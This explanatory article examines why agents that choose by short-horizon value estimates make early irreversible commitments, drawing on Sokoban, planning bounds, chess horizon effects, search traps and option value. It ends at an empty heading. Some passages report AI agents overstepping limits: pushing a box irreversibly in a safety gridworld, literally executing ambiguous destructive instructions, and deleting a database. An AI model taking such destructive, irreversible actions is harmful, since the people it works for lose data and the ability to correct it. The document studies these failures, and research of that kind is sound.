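# Early irreversible commitments by agents that follow short-horizon value estimates

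## How an early choice can fix the rest of a task

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions one after another to reach a goal. Many agents pick each action by how good it looks at that moment, which takes little computation and often works well enough. This method fails when the step that looks best now leads to a position the agent cannot leave, or could leave but doesn't. Today the problem mostly concerns language models that write code, book travel and run commands on people's computers. It is older than these models, though, and easier to see in a puzzle game.

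Sokoban, a Japanese video game from the early 1980s, takes place in a warehouse. The player walks up, down, left or right and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square, provided the square beyond is free. The player can never pull. A box in a corner therefore stays there for good, and unless the corner happens to be a target, the puzzle is lost. In this small layout `#` is a wall, `@` the player, `$` the box and `.` the target:

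```
#####
#.  #
#   #
# $@#
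##  #
#####
```

The box is three squares from its target, one to the left and two up. Moving left is the only move that pushes it closer. But the square it lands on has walls to the left and below, so the player can't push the box up from there, because they would have to stand where the lower wall is. The solution is to walk round the box and push it up first: down, left, up, up, right, up, left. The first two moves bring the box no closer to the target.

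*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the terms for such problems as they apply to language model agents. A state is the whole situation at one moment, here the positions of the player and the box. An action leads from one state to the next. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a run, and its return is the sum of its rewards. If the only reward is one point for a box on its target, every trajectory that begins by moving left has a return of 0, while the seven-move detour has a return of 1.

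A local value estimate, such as distance to the target, scores the next step but leaves out some or all of what follows. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest score, π(s) = argmax û(s, a), where û(s, a) is the score of action a in state s. "Horizon" can mean either the number of steps a task needs, which is seven here, or the number of steps the agent considers when choosing an action. With a decision horizon of one move, the distance score favours the fatal push. With three moves, the push and the detour tie. With four, the detour scores higher because it can bring the box to one square from the target instead of two.

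### Three ingredients

An agent falls into this trap only when its score omits later consequences, its action closes off the alternatives, and the consequences appear too late to inform the choice.

One way to prevent such mistakes is to improve the score the agent follows. *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system that learned Sokoban from sub-puzzles with two boxes and moved on to more boxes as its success rate rose. It could pick up facts such as "a box in a corner is lost" and apply them to other puzzles. An agent whose score penalizes boxes in corners avoids the push above while still looking only one move ahead. But this helps only with the dead ends that the score recognizes. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, point out that a legal push can lead to an unsolvable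 position three moves later. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, so there is no known fast method for solving it in general, and no known quick score that catches every such position.

A longer horizon also doesn't help when the score leaves out the loss. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a Sokoban-like room where the agent only has to reach a goal square, but a box stands in the way. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step, and the box's position doesn't affect its score. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the direct route, which pushes the box into the corner, earns 45 on the visible score and 35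 on the hidden one, while the detour earns 43 on both. An agent that planned every move to the end using the visible score would still push the box into the corner. If it could see the hidden score and planned with that instead, it would take the detour. The push is irreversible but doesn't stop the agent from reaching its goal, so the loss falls on whoever wanted to move the box again.

When every action is reversible, an agent that follows a poor score can still undo a bad choice. *PACE* (2026), a study of when agents should stop to decide again, contrasts Sokoban with the sliding puzzle, in which numbered tiles shift into a single gap. A wrong slide wastes moves, and a greedy player may go round in circles, but the player can always slide the tile back. Mazes are similar, because a walker can turn round in a blind corridor. Such a corridor is called a dead end in everyday speech, but it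 is not one in the strict sense, which is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal or a safe state.

Timing also affects whether an early choice fixes the outcome. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) studied tool-using agents that sometimes received misleading information at the first step. The researchers trained a predictor to forecast success or failure from that step, then applied it to runs in which clean evidence arrived later. Its accuracy score for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 0.516, where 0.5 is chance, so the first step no longer fixed the outcome when a correction could still arrive in time. The result covers one small model and does not mean that most of those runs ended well. An agent could also express doubt about the bad evidence and still follow it.

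### Dead ends and settling

Some early choices lead to states that the environment won't let an agent leave, but agents also get stuck in states they could leave. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of an assistant booking a flight. The user asks for a departure "not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records "before 6 p.m." and then considers only those earlier flights. The user rejects one or more proposals, and each further question narrows the choice within the wrong set of flights. The assistant can tell from the rejections that something is wrong, but not which earlier interpretation caused it.

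The agent could change course here, because the evening flight is still on sale and one check of the departure time would bring it back into consideration. The agent has settled, meaning that it has stopped revising although it still could. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) reserves the term "premature commitment" for the harmful case, in which settling early prevents useful revision. The term also fits an irreversible act if the agent could first have obtained evidence that would have changed its choice.

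Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested situations similar to the flight example on a large scale. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing a function or solving a school maths problem into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% compared with receiving everything at once. The models filled gaps with guesses, offered finished answers too early and then relied on those answers when the remaining pieces arrived. By the end of each conversation the model had all the information it needed, so the failures were recoverable. *Found in Conversation* (2026) supports this interpretation. The models it tested lost at least 31% before being trained for such conversations, and the training recovered 75% to 100% of the gap.

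Settling may account for only part of the 39%. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that a tentative early assumption is not simply a mistake, and that the simulated users did not correct wrong assumptions. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested models that look up documents, some systems lost accuracy as soon as the researchers reworded the question into conversational clues. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. Laban and Hayashi did not consider their simulated conversations representative of real ones, though they expected real ones to go worse.

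*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly treats the figure as evidence for the mechanism, but not as a guide to the size of the effect in coding work, where agents use tools and change files. The book gives the example of a coding agent that misreads a request and is corrected three turns later. By then, each new instruction requires the model to repair code whose structure keeps reproducing the misunderstanding. The book recommends restarting from an up-to-date specification, which helps when the agent has settled on a mistaken reading but not when it has reached a dead end.

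The two can also occur in the same run. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes instructions with verbs such as "finalize", which might mean saving a document or sending it. In five such cases, no model pointed out the ambiguity. Where a model happened to choose the less risky reading, the study calls the result "safety-by-luck". In two other cases, models carried out an ambiguous destructive instruction literally. A draft that was wrongly saved can still be sent later, but correcting the misreading does not bring back a message that has already been sent.

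### How a language model agent works

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, called the prefix. The system then picks one, either the most probable or a weighted random draw, and adds it to the prefix before the model computes the next. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) writes the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

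P(y₁, …, y_T) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Greedy decoding means always choosing the most probable next token, but that probability doesn't measure how likely the task is to succeed.

An agent runs this process in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. If a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file, the model may first write a request to read the file. The surrounding software carries out the request, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool request. In ReAct, a common form of this loop described by Kumar and Cohen, the model alternates between a "Thought" about the current state and an "Action".

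Codex normally keeps the old prompt unchanged and adds new text to the end, so that it can reuse earlier computation. An early misreading therefore stays in the text on which every later step depends, and any correction comes after it. The model can still follow the correction, because the earlier text changes the probabilities without ruling out any response. When the text grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a similar agent, warns that instructions from early in a conversation may get lost at that point.

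According to the same guide, Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. These copies cannot reverse actions on remote databases, live services or deployments, so protection has to be in place beforehand, through permission rules or a mode in which the agent proposes a plan without editing the source files.

A language model agent usually has no explicit value function, meaning a component that takes a state and outputs the expected future return, though some systems add one. Calling the agent's preferences "local value estimates" is therefore a modelling assumption, which Wang and colleagues make openly. They treat step-by-step reasoning as if the model scored each possible next step, for instance by how plausible it looks, and took the highest-scoring one. They do not assume that the score tracks future return. Evidence is needed to show whether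 real agents behave this way.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report evidence of value estimates inside language models. They treat the prefix as the state and the next output as the action, and define value as the chance that continuing from there ends in a correct answer. They could predict this value from fewer than 1% of the units in a layer. Switching off the top 1% in single layers of one model cut its accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while switching off random units had little effect. They call this causal evidence preliminary.

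In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of Qwen3-8B, a small model, that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. The model backtracked on its reasoning less often when they pushed its activity up along that direction, and more often when they pushed it down.

These results only partly fit the assumption. Both signals concern eventual success, so they are not inherently short-sighted. Jiang and colleagues also found that raising the value of one option in the user's message did not make the model choose it more often. The signal seems to affect whether the model persists with a course more than how it ranks the next steps, which makes it relevant to settling rather than to greedy choice.

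### What each kind of evidence can show

Wang and colleagues prove that greedy choice can do arbitrarily badly in some environment. Their proof does not establish how often real tasks resemble that environment or whether a given agent chooses greedily.

Controlled experiments can identify causes because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, but the tasks are usually artificial. Leike and colleagues regard their gridworlds as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that misbehaves in a ten-by-ten grid is unlikely to be safe in a harder environment. Good behaviour in the grid is much weaker evidence that an algorithm will be safe elsewhere.

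Benchmarks give failure rates over many tasks for the models and conditions tested. These rates quickly become outdated as models change. Most benchmarks also score only the final result, so a failed run looks the same whether the agent reached a dead end or settled on a wrong answer it could have revised.

Incident reports come from real use, so they can establish that a failure, such as an agent deleting a database, happens outside the laboratory. They cannot give its frequency, because nobody files reports on the runs that went well. They also rarely record what the agent would have done with one more piece of evidence, which an investigator would need to know before calling its commitment premature.

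## What planning theory proves about short-sighted choice

Two actions are enough to show that greedy choice can fail. The first proposition of Wang and colleagues puts an agent in a state where it can take action a or action b, and its score ranks a higher. Neither action pays anything straight away. Each leads to a state with a single remaining move, and that move ends the task:

```
start --a--> s_a ----> end    reward 0
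start --b--> s_b ----> end    reward M
```

The greedy agent takes action *a* and earns 0, while action *b* would have earned *M*. Because *M* can be any positive number, the loss has no upper limit. The state after *a* is a dead end, like the Sokoban position with the box in the corner.

How much this proves depends on where the score comes from. Wang and colleagues take the score as given, then build an environment in which its top-ranked action is wrong. This proves that no score fixed without regard to the environment is safe in every environment.

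The argument does not apply to a score that depends on the environment. The optimal action value, written Q\*(s, a), is the return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. In the example, Q\* is 0 for a and M for b, so a greedy agent that uses it takes b. Choosing greedily by Q\* is optimal in every environment, because each step keeps the best possible return attainable.

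Scores trained on final outcomes fall in between. Such a score might estimate how likely the agent is to succeed if it takes an action and then continues as it usually does. The signal that Xu and colleagues found inside language models is roughly this kind of score. If the estimates are exact, choosing the highest-scoring action at each step does at least as well as the agent's usual behaviour. It can still fall short of the best possible result, because the agent may usually make mistakes after b. The proposition doesn't cover these scores, but Wang and colleagues extend their conclusion to agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They argue that such agents plan during training and can't revise an early commitment during a run. That may be a fair criticism of particular agents, but it doesn't follow from the proof.

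Wang and colleagues first define the greedy policy as picking the action with the highest immediate reward, but both immediate rewards in the two-action example are 0, so that policy would face a tie. This is easy to fix by setting the immediate reward for action a to 1, so that the greedy agent receives 1 instead of M.

### Wider search and deeper search

One natural response is to keep several candidate paths open. Beam search does this by keeping the B partial trajectories with the highest accumulated scores. Wang and colleagues construct a case where it fails, with one good action scored 0 and B+1 decoys scored 1 each. With a beam of width 3, three of the four decoys fill the beam, and the search drops the good action before reaching its reward. A wider beam would keep the good path, but if the search also picks its final answer by accumulated score, it will still choose a decoy with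 a score of 1 over the good path with a score of 0.

Unlike the first failure, this one usually doesn't commit the agent right away, because the search runs in simulation and dropping a path from the beam changes nothing in the world. Until the agent carries out a decoy, it could search again with a better score and find the good action.

Looking ahead does better in the two-action example. In the third proposition, the agent knows the true rules of the environment and can simulate what follows each action. It finds a reward of 0 after a and M after b, so it takes b. Wang and colleagues conclude that even one step of lookahead is strictly stronger, in the worst case, than any choice by step-wise scores, but this holds only for scores that rank a above b. The lookahead agent also has access to the true rewards, which the greedy agent never had.

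The paper also counts lookahead steps inconsistently. In this proof, one-step lookahead (k = 1) adds two rewards, one for the action itself and one for the move after it. The appendix defines k-step lookahead as the sum of k rewards, so k = 1 covers only the first. Under that definition, the totals for a and b are both 0, the bad score breaks the tie, and the agent takes a. A finite lookahead still solves the example, but it requires k = 2.

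The appendix goes on to ask what happens when the reward lies just out of view. Let H be the number of steps in the task and R_max the largest reward that any single step can give. Wang and colleagues build an environment in which a k-step lookahead agent loses at least

R_max × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For a task of 41 steps and a lookahead of 3, the loss is ten times R_max. The environment is a row of ten forks. At each fork the good path and the decoy path both pay nothing for three steps. On the fourth step the good path pays R_max and the decoy path pays nothing, and then both arrive at the next fork. The agent sees three zeros on each side, its score breaks the tie the wrong way, and the same thing happens ten times over. If it tossed a coin instead, it would collect half the reward on average.

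The two paths rejoin after every fork, so an agent that misses one reward can still get the next. The result therefore concerns repeated short-sightedness, not early commitment. It would become a case of commitment if the task had a single fork at the start, with the decoy path giving no reward for the rest of the task and the good path giving R_max on every step after the third. The agent would still see three zeros on both sides, but one wrong choice would lose it 38 times R_max, almost four times the total of the ten missed rewards in the original task.

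### How much an inaccurate score can cost

These constructions show how bad things can get when the score is unrestricted. An older result covers scores that are roughly right. It uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value. The optimal value V\*(s) is the largest discounted return that an agent can expect from state s. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider an agent whose estimates of V\* are off by at most ε in every state. At each step the agent adds an action's immediate reward to the discounted estimate for the next state and takes the action with the highest total. They prove that it loses at most

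2γε / (1 − γ)

compared with acting optimally. They credit the result to a 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas and tighten it by a factor of γ.

The proof starts at the state where the agent has its largest loss, L. The agent can prefer the wrong action there only if the estimates are wrong. At worst, they are ε too high for what follows the wrong action and ε too low for what follows the right one. After one step of discounting, this error adds at most 2γε to the loss. From the next state onwards, the agent can lose at most L again, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

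Singh and Yee also give a version for agents that score actions directly, as in the two-action example. If every estimated action value is within ε of Q\*, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This explains how greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad in one theorem but have a bounded loss in the other. To rank a above b when their true values are 0 and M, the score must be wrong by at least M/2 on one of them, so the loss can grow without limit only if the error does too.

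Suppose each step pays between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. The best possible return is then 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 1.98, about 2% of that. With ε = 0.5, the limit is 99, which guarantees almost nothing, even though ε is only 0.5% of the range of possible values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the same multiplier to state that a 1% error in the values yields at most a 198% error in the result, and calls this "pessimistic but finite". If both percentages refer to the range from 0 to 100, a loss of 198% is impossible, so the bound rules nothing out.

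Lookahead tightens the limit. An agent that looks h steps ahead with an exact model and uses its estimates only at the end behaves like a one-step agent with better estimates, accurate to within γʰ⁻¹ε. Its loss is therefore at most 2γʰε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 the limits are:

| Error ε | 1 step ahead | 50 steps ahead | 460 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 60.5 | 0.98 |

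When the discount factor γ is close to 1, an agent can simulate fifty steps perfectly and still face more than half of the original worst-case loss. Rewards beyond those steps count for a lot, so poor value estimates at the end of the lookahead still matter.

The formula assumes that the agent plans again after every step. If it carries out all h steps before planning again, the same argument applied to blocks of h steps gives a bound of 2γʰε/(1 − γʰ). For h = 50 and ε = 0.5, this bound is 1.5 instead of 60.5. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) has a similar bound for tasks of fixed length H, where the agent uses stored estimates only once every h steps. The loss is at most (2H/h)ε, so for a 40-step task the bound falls from 80ε at h = 1 to 20ε at h = 4.

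An agent that replans at every step can keep putting off a move whose payoff always appears at the end of its plan, even though it would eventually make the move if it followed the plan through. This is a problem for the view that an agent should always commit to one action at a time, which Wang and colleagues list among the requirements for coherent planning. These are worst-case limits, though, and they assume an exact model of the world. When the model is wrong, replanning lets the agent respond to what happened.

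### What the bound leaves out

The error ε is the largest error in any state, not the average. A Sokoban score that is accurate for nearly every position but misses one kind of lost corner has a large ε, so the theorem gives only a weak limit on its loss. Computing ε also requires knowing V\*. Singh and Yee therefore describe a substitute, δ, which measures how far an estimate changes when the agent recalculates it from one step further on. The true error is at most δ/(1 − γ), so the limit on the loss becomes 2γδ/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 that is 19,800δ. An engineer can measure δ, but the guarantee is useful only when δ is tiny.

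Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in discounted reward need not mean that the agent nearly succeeded, so they recommend choosing rewards and discount factors carefully. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 40 steps away, and γ is 0.9. The discounted value of that reward is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015. This is also the difference in value between a state from which the agent can reach the goal and a dead end from which it never can. Estimates accurate to within 0.01 can therefore rank the dead end higher.

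An agent can also account for rare disasters by changing how it weighs uncertain outcomes. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) replaces the average over possible next states with a more general measure of risk, which can give bad outcomes extra weight. The same limit, 2γε/(1 − γ), holds, but V\* is now the best value under that measure, and the estimates have to approximate that value accurately.

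### The horizon effect in chess

Chess programs used this kind of lookahead long before language models. The rules model the game exactly, so the only errors come from stopping the search early and scoring the position where it stops. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called the resulting problem the horizon effect. Programs of the time searched a fixed number of half-moves (single turns by one player) and then scored the final position, often after checking whether any captures would change the balance. Later consequences that this final evaluation missed had no effect on which move the program chose.

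Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives the example of a white bishop attacked by a pawn. If the bishop retreats, another black pawn advances and traps it. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* remarks that any human player sees at once that the bishop is lost. A program that searches three half-moves initially finds the same result: the bishop retreats, the pawn advances, White makes some other move, and Black captures the bishop. The program then finds an alternative, a pawn push in the centre that attacks a black knight. Black takes the pawn and the bishop retreats, which uses up the three half-moves. No capture wins the bishop in that position, so the program scores the bishop as saved and only a pawn as lost.

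The trap is still there on the next turn, so the program gives up a rook for a bishop, which again pushes the loss past the end of its search. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a clearly winning position into a hopeless one. No move could have saved the trapped bishop, but the program could have kept the other pieces it gave away.

Berliner called this the negative horizon effect. In the positive horizon effect, a program takes a gain too soon. In one of his examples, White has a pawn close to promotion. Advancing it at once forces Black to give up a knight for it, and a search of three half-moves finds that gain. White could instead make two quiet bishop moves, which Black cannot prevent, and then promote the pawn to a queen without allowing that trade. But the new queen appears beyond the search horizon, so the program advances the pawn at once,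 and the exchange rules out the better plan. Berliner thought that even a search of five half-moves could not be expected to find that plan, but that general knowledge, such as knowing that White can attack the black knight, might be enough.

Extending the search does not remove the problem. Some programs of the period looked two half-moves further along any new best line. This caught threats that take one move to carry out but missed those that take two. Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" was inadequate. He proposed applying the same rules to the final check as to the main search, or keeping a description of each danger found during the search so that the final check could look for it again.

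### Traps in Monte Carlo tree search

A different kind of search doesn't stop at a fixed depth. Monte Carlo tree search runs many simulated continuations and spends more of them on actions that have done well so far. In its most common version, UCT, the simulation picks at each state the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c √(ln n(s) / n(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that took action a in state s, n(s) is the number of visits to s, n(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a in s, and c sets how much the search favours rarely tried actions. Given unlimited simulations, UCT finds the best move. FLARE, Wang and colleagues' planning method for language model agents, uses nearly the same rule.

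With limited simulations, UCT can miss losses that are only a few moves away. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, define a search trap as the position after a move that gives the opponent a forced win. The trap's level is the depth of the winning line, and an exhaustive search one half-move deeper than that always finds the trap. Such traps are common in chess. At the 47th half-move, about 12% of the grandmaster games they examined had one within a few half-moves. Traps are rare or absent in Go, where one line of play seldom ends the game abruptly while another continues for dozens of moves.

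Ramanujan and colleagues then gave UCT as much computation as an exhaustive search would need to find each trap. On their scale, −1 is a certain loss, so a trap move should score close to −1. In their example with a level-1 trap, UCT scored the trap move at −0.250 and its best move at −0.083. In the level-7 example, the corresponding scores were +0.004 and +0.011, so UCT rated a certain loss as a slight advantage. With ten times the computation, UCT still did not score the deeper traps below about −0.15, although it found the level-7 trap in some runs.

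With a level-7 trap, UCT spent nearly 95% of its time on positions more than seven half-moves deep, so its failure was not caused by searching too shallowly. A more likely explanation is the way it averages results. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies. One wins by force, and the other 29 leave the player slightly better off, at +0.1 each. The true value is −1, because a good opponent picks the winning reply, but a plain average over the 30 is about +0.06. UCT shifts towards the winning reply as evidence builds up, but it first has to discover that this reply leads to a win, and the same averaging problem occurs at the next level down.

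*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) reports that averaging also makes early poor choices slow to correct, because old results stay in the average and new ones have to outweigh them. The search can therefore settle on a worse line before any move is played, and keep directing simulations away from the better line while it is still open. The paper also looks for milder traps, where a wrong move gives the opponent a clear advantage instead of a win. Of 50 grandmaster games, 52% contained at least one position where searches of two and eight half-moves disagreed sharply about the value of the best move.

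When Ramanujan and colleagues removed all chess knowledge except the rules, UCT beat exhaustive searches of four and six half-moves with success rates of 94% and 96%. It lost this advantage once both could use a good evaluation function. Some of UCT's difficulty in chess comes from an opponent who keeps switching to better replies. A search for a single agent can settle on one good line, which avoids the exponential slowdown found in two-player games. An agent that edits files or books flights usually has no opponent, so the chess results are more useful as a warning about averages than as a forecast of how often such an agent will fall into a trap.

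### When looking further makes the choice worse

*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proved that more search can make decisions worse. In an infinite class of games, searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random, even though the search follows the rules of the game perfectly. Researchers call this lookahead pathology.

Evaluation errors can grow as search passes them up the tree. If all ten available moves in a position lose, and a scoring function misjudges each resulting position with an independent probability of 10%, the chance that at least one losing move looks safe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Scoring the original position directly would be wrong only 10% of the time. In positions with several good moves, the errors partly cancel, so whether deeper search helps depends on how common each kind of position is.

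Lookahead pathology, in which searching deeper leads to worse choices, is much milder in most real games because neighbouring positions resemble each other. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarizes the causes identified in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010). Pathology is worst when there are many moves to choose from, when nearby positions differ widely in value, and when the scoring function can give only a few distinct values. Nau and colleagues found cases in two chess endgames, a version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding puzzle. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reports that modelling scoring errors realistically is enough to eliminate the pathology in mathematical models of two-player search, which matches the practical experience that programs play better when they search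 deeper. Pathology can still matter outside board games, and *Thinking Too Much* studies it in characters that find their way across the maps of commercial computer games.

Nguyen and Ramanujan extended the question to UCT. In their artificial games, a parameter sets how often a move other than the best one loses. When every such move loses, they prove that UCT shows lookahead pathology even with a perfect scoring function, provided that the exploration constant c is at least √(N³/(2 ln N)) for a search of N positions. For N = 1,000 this is about 8,500, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4 for chess. With c that large, UCT spreads its effort almost evenly, so the theorem doesn't apply to searches anyone would run in practice. Their empirical results are more telling. They found pathology in experiments on a range of these games, and in about 40 to 50% of the chess positions they sampled,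 a strong engine judged that more than nine out of ten alternatives to the best move changed who was winning.

### Planning with an inaccurate model

Games have exact rules, but an agent in a company's computer system has to predict what a command will do, and the prediction may be wrong. In the two-action example, a model that swaps the two outcomes makes the lookahead agent choose a, even though b is better. Longer simulations create more chances for such mistakes. If each simulated step has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, a three-step simulation stays correct 86% of the time and a 50-step simulation 8% of the time.

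Theorems about planning with a learned model must account for two sources of error, the model and the value estimates at the end of the lookahead. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) accounts for both, and *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) adds a third, the planner's failure to find the best action sequence under its own model. A longer lookahead reduces the effect of errors in the final value estimates but increases the effect of model errors.

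The effect can be strong enough that an agent does better by planning as if the future mattered less than it does. Nan Jiang and colleagues showed this in 2015 for models estimated from limited data. A simple bound gives the idea. Let γ₀ be the true discount factor, γ the lower one used for planning, and τ the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. With known rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

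1/(1 − γ₀) − 1/(1 − γ) + 2γτ/(1 − γ)².

The first two terms limit the loss from ignoring the distant future, and the last limits the loss from relying on an inaccurate model, so how far ahead an agent should plan depends on how accurate its model is. For example, if γ₀ = 0.99 and the model misplaces half a percent of the probability, planning with the true discount factor limits the loss to 99 out of a possible 100. Planning with 0.98 lowers the limit to 74.5, of which 50 comes from short-sightedness and 24.5 from the model. If the model is ten times more accurate, the true discount factor gives the lower limit, 9.9 compared with about 52 for 0.98.

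Lowering the discount factor reduces the weight of all distant consequences, including those that the model predicts well. A dead end 60 steps away may be perfectly predictable and still count for little. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) analyses an alternative, in which the agent plans as though it will take a random action some fixed fraction of the time. This lowers the estimated value of long plans that work only if every step goes right, while distant rewards keep their full weight. The agent also tends to avoid states where one wrong action would be fatal, as long as the reward counts the fatal outcome as a loss.

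## Acting before learning when a choice cannot be undone

An agent that is unsure how an action will turn out can sometimes find out before it commits. Suppose an irreversible action gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so acting is better than doing nothing. The agent could also wait, which loses 5 but reveals the outcome in advance. Waiting, then acting only if the outcome is a gain, has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55.

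An agent that ignores future learning assumes it will face the same gamble later, worth 20, so it values waiting at 20 − 5 = 15 and acts at once. Its probabilities are correct and it considers the later decision, but it plans that decision as if it would still have only today's information. The commitment is premature because the evidence would have changed the agent's choice 40% of the time.

Whether the agent should wait depends on how much it still loses if it can undo a bad outcome. If reversing the outcome leaves a net loss of u instead of 100, acting now is worth 60 − 0.4u, which beats waiting when u is below 12.5. With u = 10, acting is worth 56, so the agent should act now and reverse the outcome if it is bad. With u = 50, acting is worth only 40, so the agent should wait. A coding agent that edits a file after saving a copy is close to the first case, while one that deletes records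 from a live database without a backup may face a much larger loss than in the second.

The check also has to be accurate enough. If it gives the right answer with probability r, acting only on good news has an expected value of 100 × (0.6r − 0.4(1 − r)), or 100r − 40, before subtracting the 5 lost by waiting. With that loss included, waiting is better than acting at once only if r is above 0.65. A check that is right 60% of the time would add nothing even if waiting lost no value.

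### Quasi-option value

Economists first worked out this effect for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a natural area or develop it when development is permanent and the future benefits are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. The owner who leaves the land alone at first, and learns the benefits before the second period, can expect

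V = B₁ + E[max{B₂(preserve), B₂(develop)}].

Here B₁ is the benefit of the untouched land in the first period, the two B₂ terms are the uncertain later benefits, and E is the average over what the owner might learn. An owner who ignores learning reverses the order and picks the option with the better average:

V\* = B₁ + max{E[B₂(preserve)], E[B₂(develop)]}.

The difference V − V\* is the quasi-option value. It can't be negative, because choosing after learning does at least as well on average as choosing before. In the numerical example it is 55 − 15 = 40, because waiting gives a 40% chance of avoiding a loss of 100.

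Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that replacing uncertain quantities with their averages leads even a risk-neutral planner to make irreversible decisions too often. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Fisher concedes that using averages this way may seem irrational, but says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, have done it.

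The same reasoning applies to investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a firm that can build a factory for $800 that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50 with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net value of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. Under the usual business-school rule, which recommends any investment whose expected returns exceed its cost, the firm would build at once. Pindyck instead counts the lost option to wait as part of the cost, which raises it from $800 to $1,186, more than the $1,100 the factory is worth.

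Waiting isn't always the better choice, even here. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build immediately, because a year's lost income would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that an agent should commit only when it would lose more by waiting than the information is expected to be worth. In the numerical example, the agent should wait as long as it would lose less than 40 by doing so.

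Dixit and Pindyck developed the investment approach in a 1994 book, and Fisher argues that their option value is formally the same as the environmental one. In the example, however, the two values differ. Dixit and Pindyck compare the best plan that allows for waiting and learning, worth 55, with the best plan that ignores learning, which is to act now for 20. The difference is 35, while the environmental value is 40. Fisher's subtraction works only if the decision maker would wait in both cases, and here an agent that ignores learning acts now. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, correctly distinguishes quasi-option value, which is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, from the Dixit–Pindyck value, which is the net gain from waiting. An engineer needs the quasi-option value to decide how much to spend on a check, and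 the Dixit–Pindyck value to work out how much an existing check improves the outcome.

The prospect of learning usually favours the more flexible choice, but there are exceptions when the decision is how much to commit, not whether to. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this effect holds more widely than economists had recognized. It fails for decision makers who are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

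### Why replanning fails where dead ends exist

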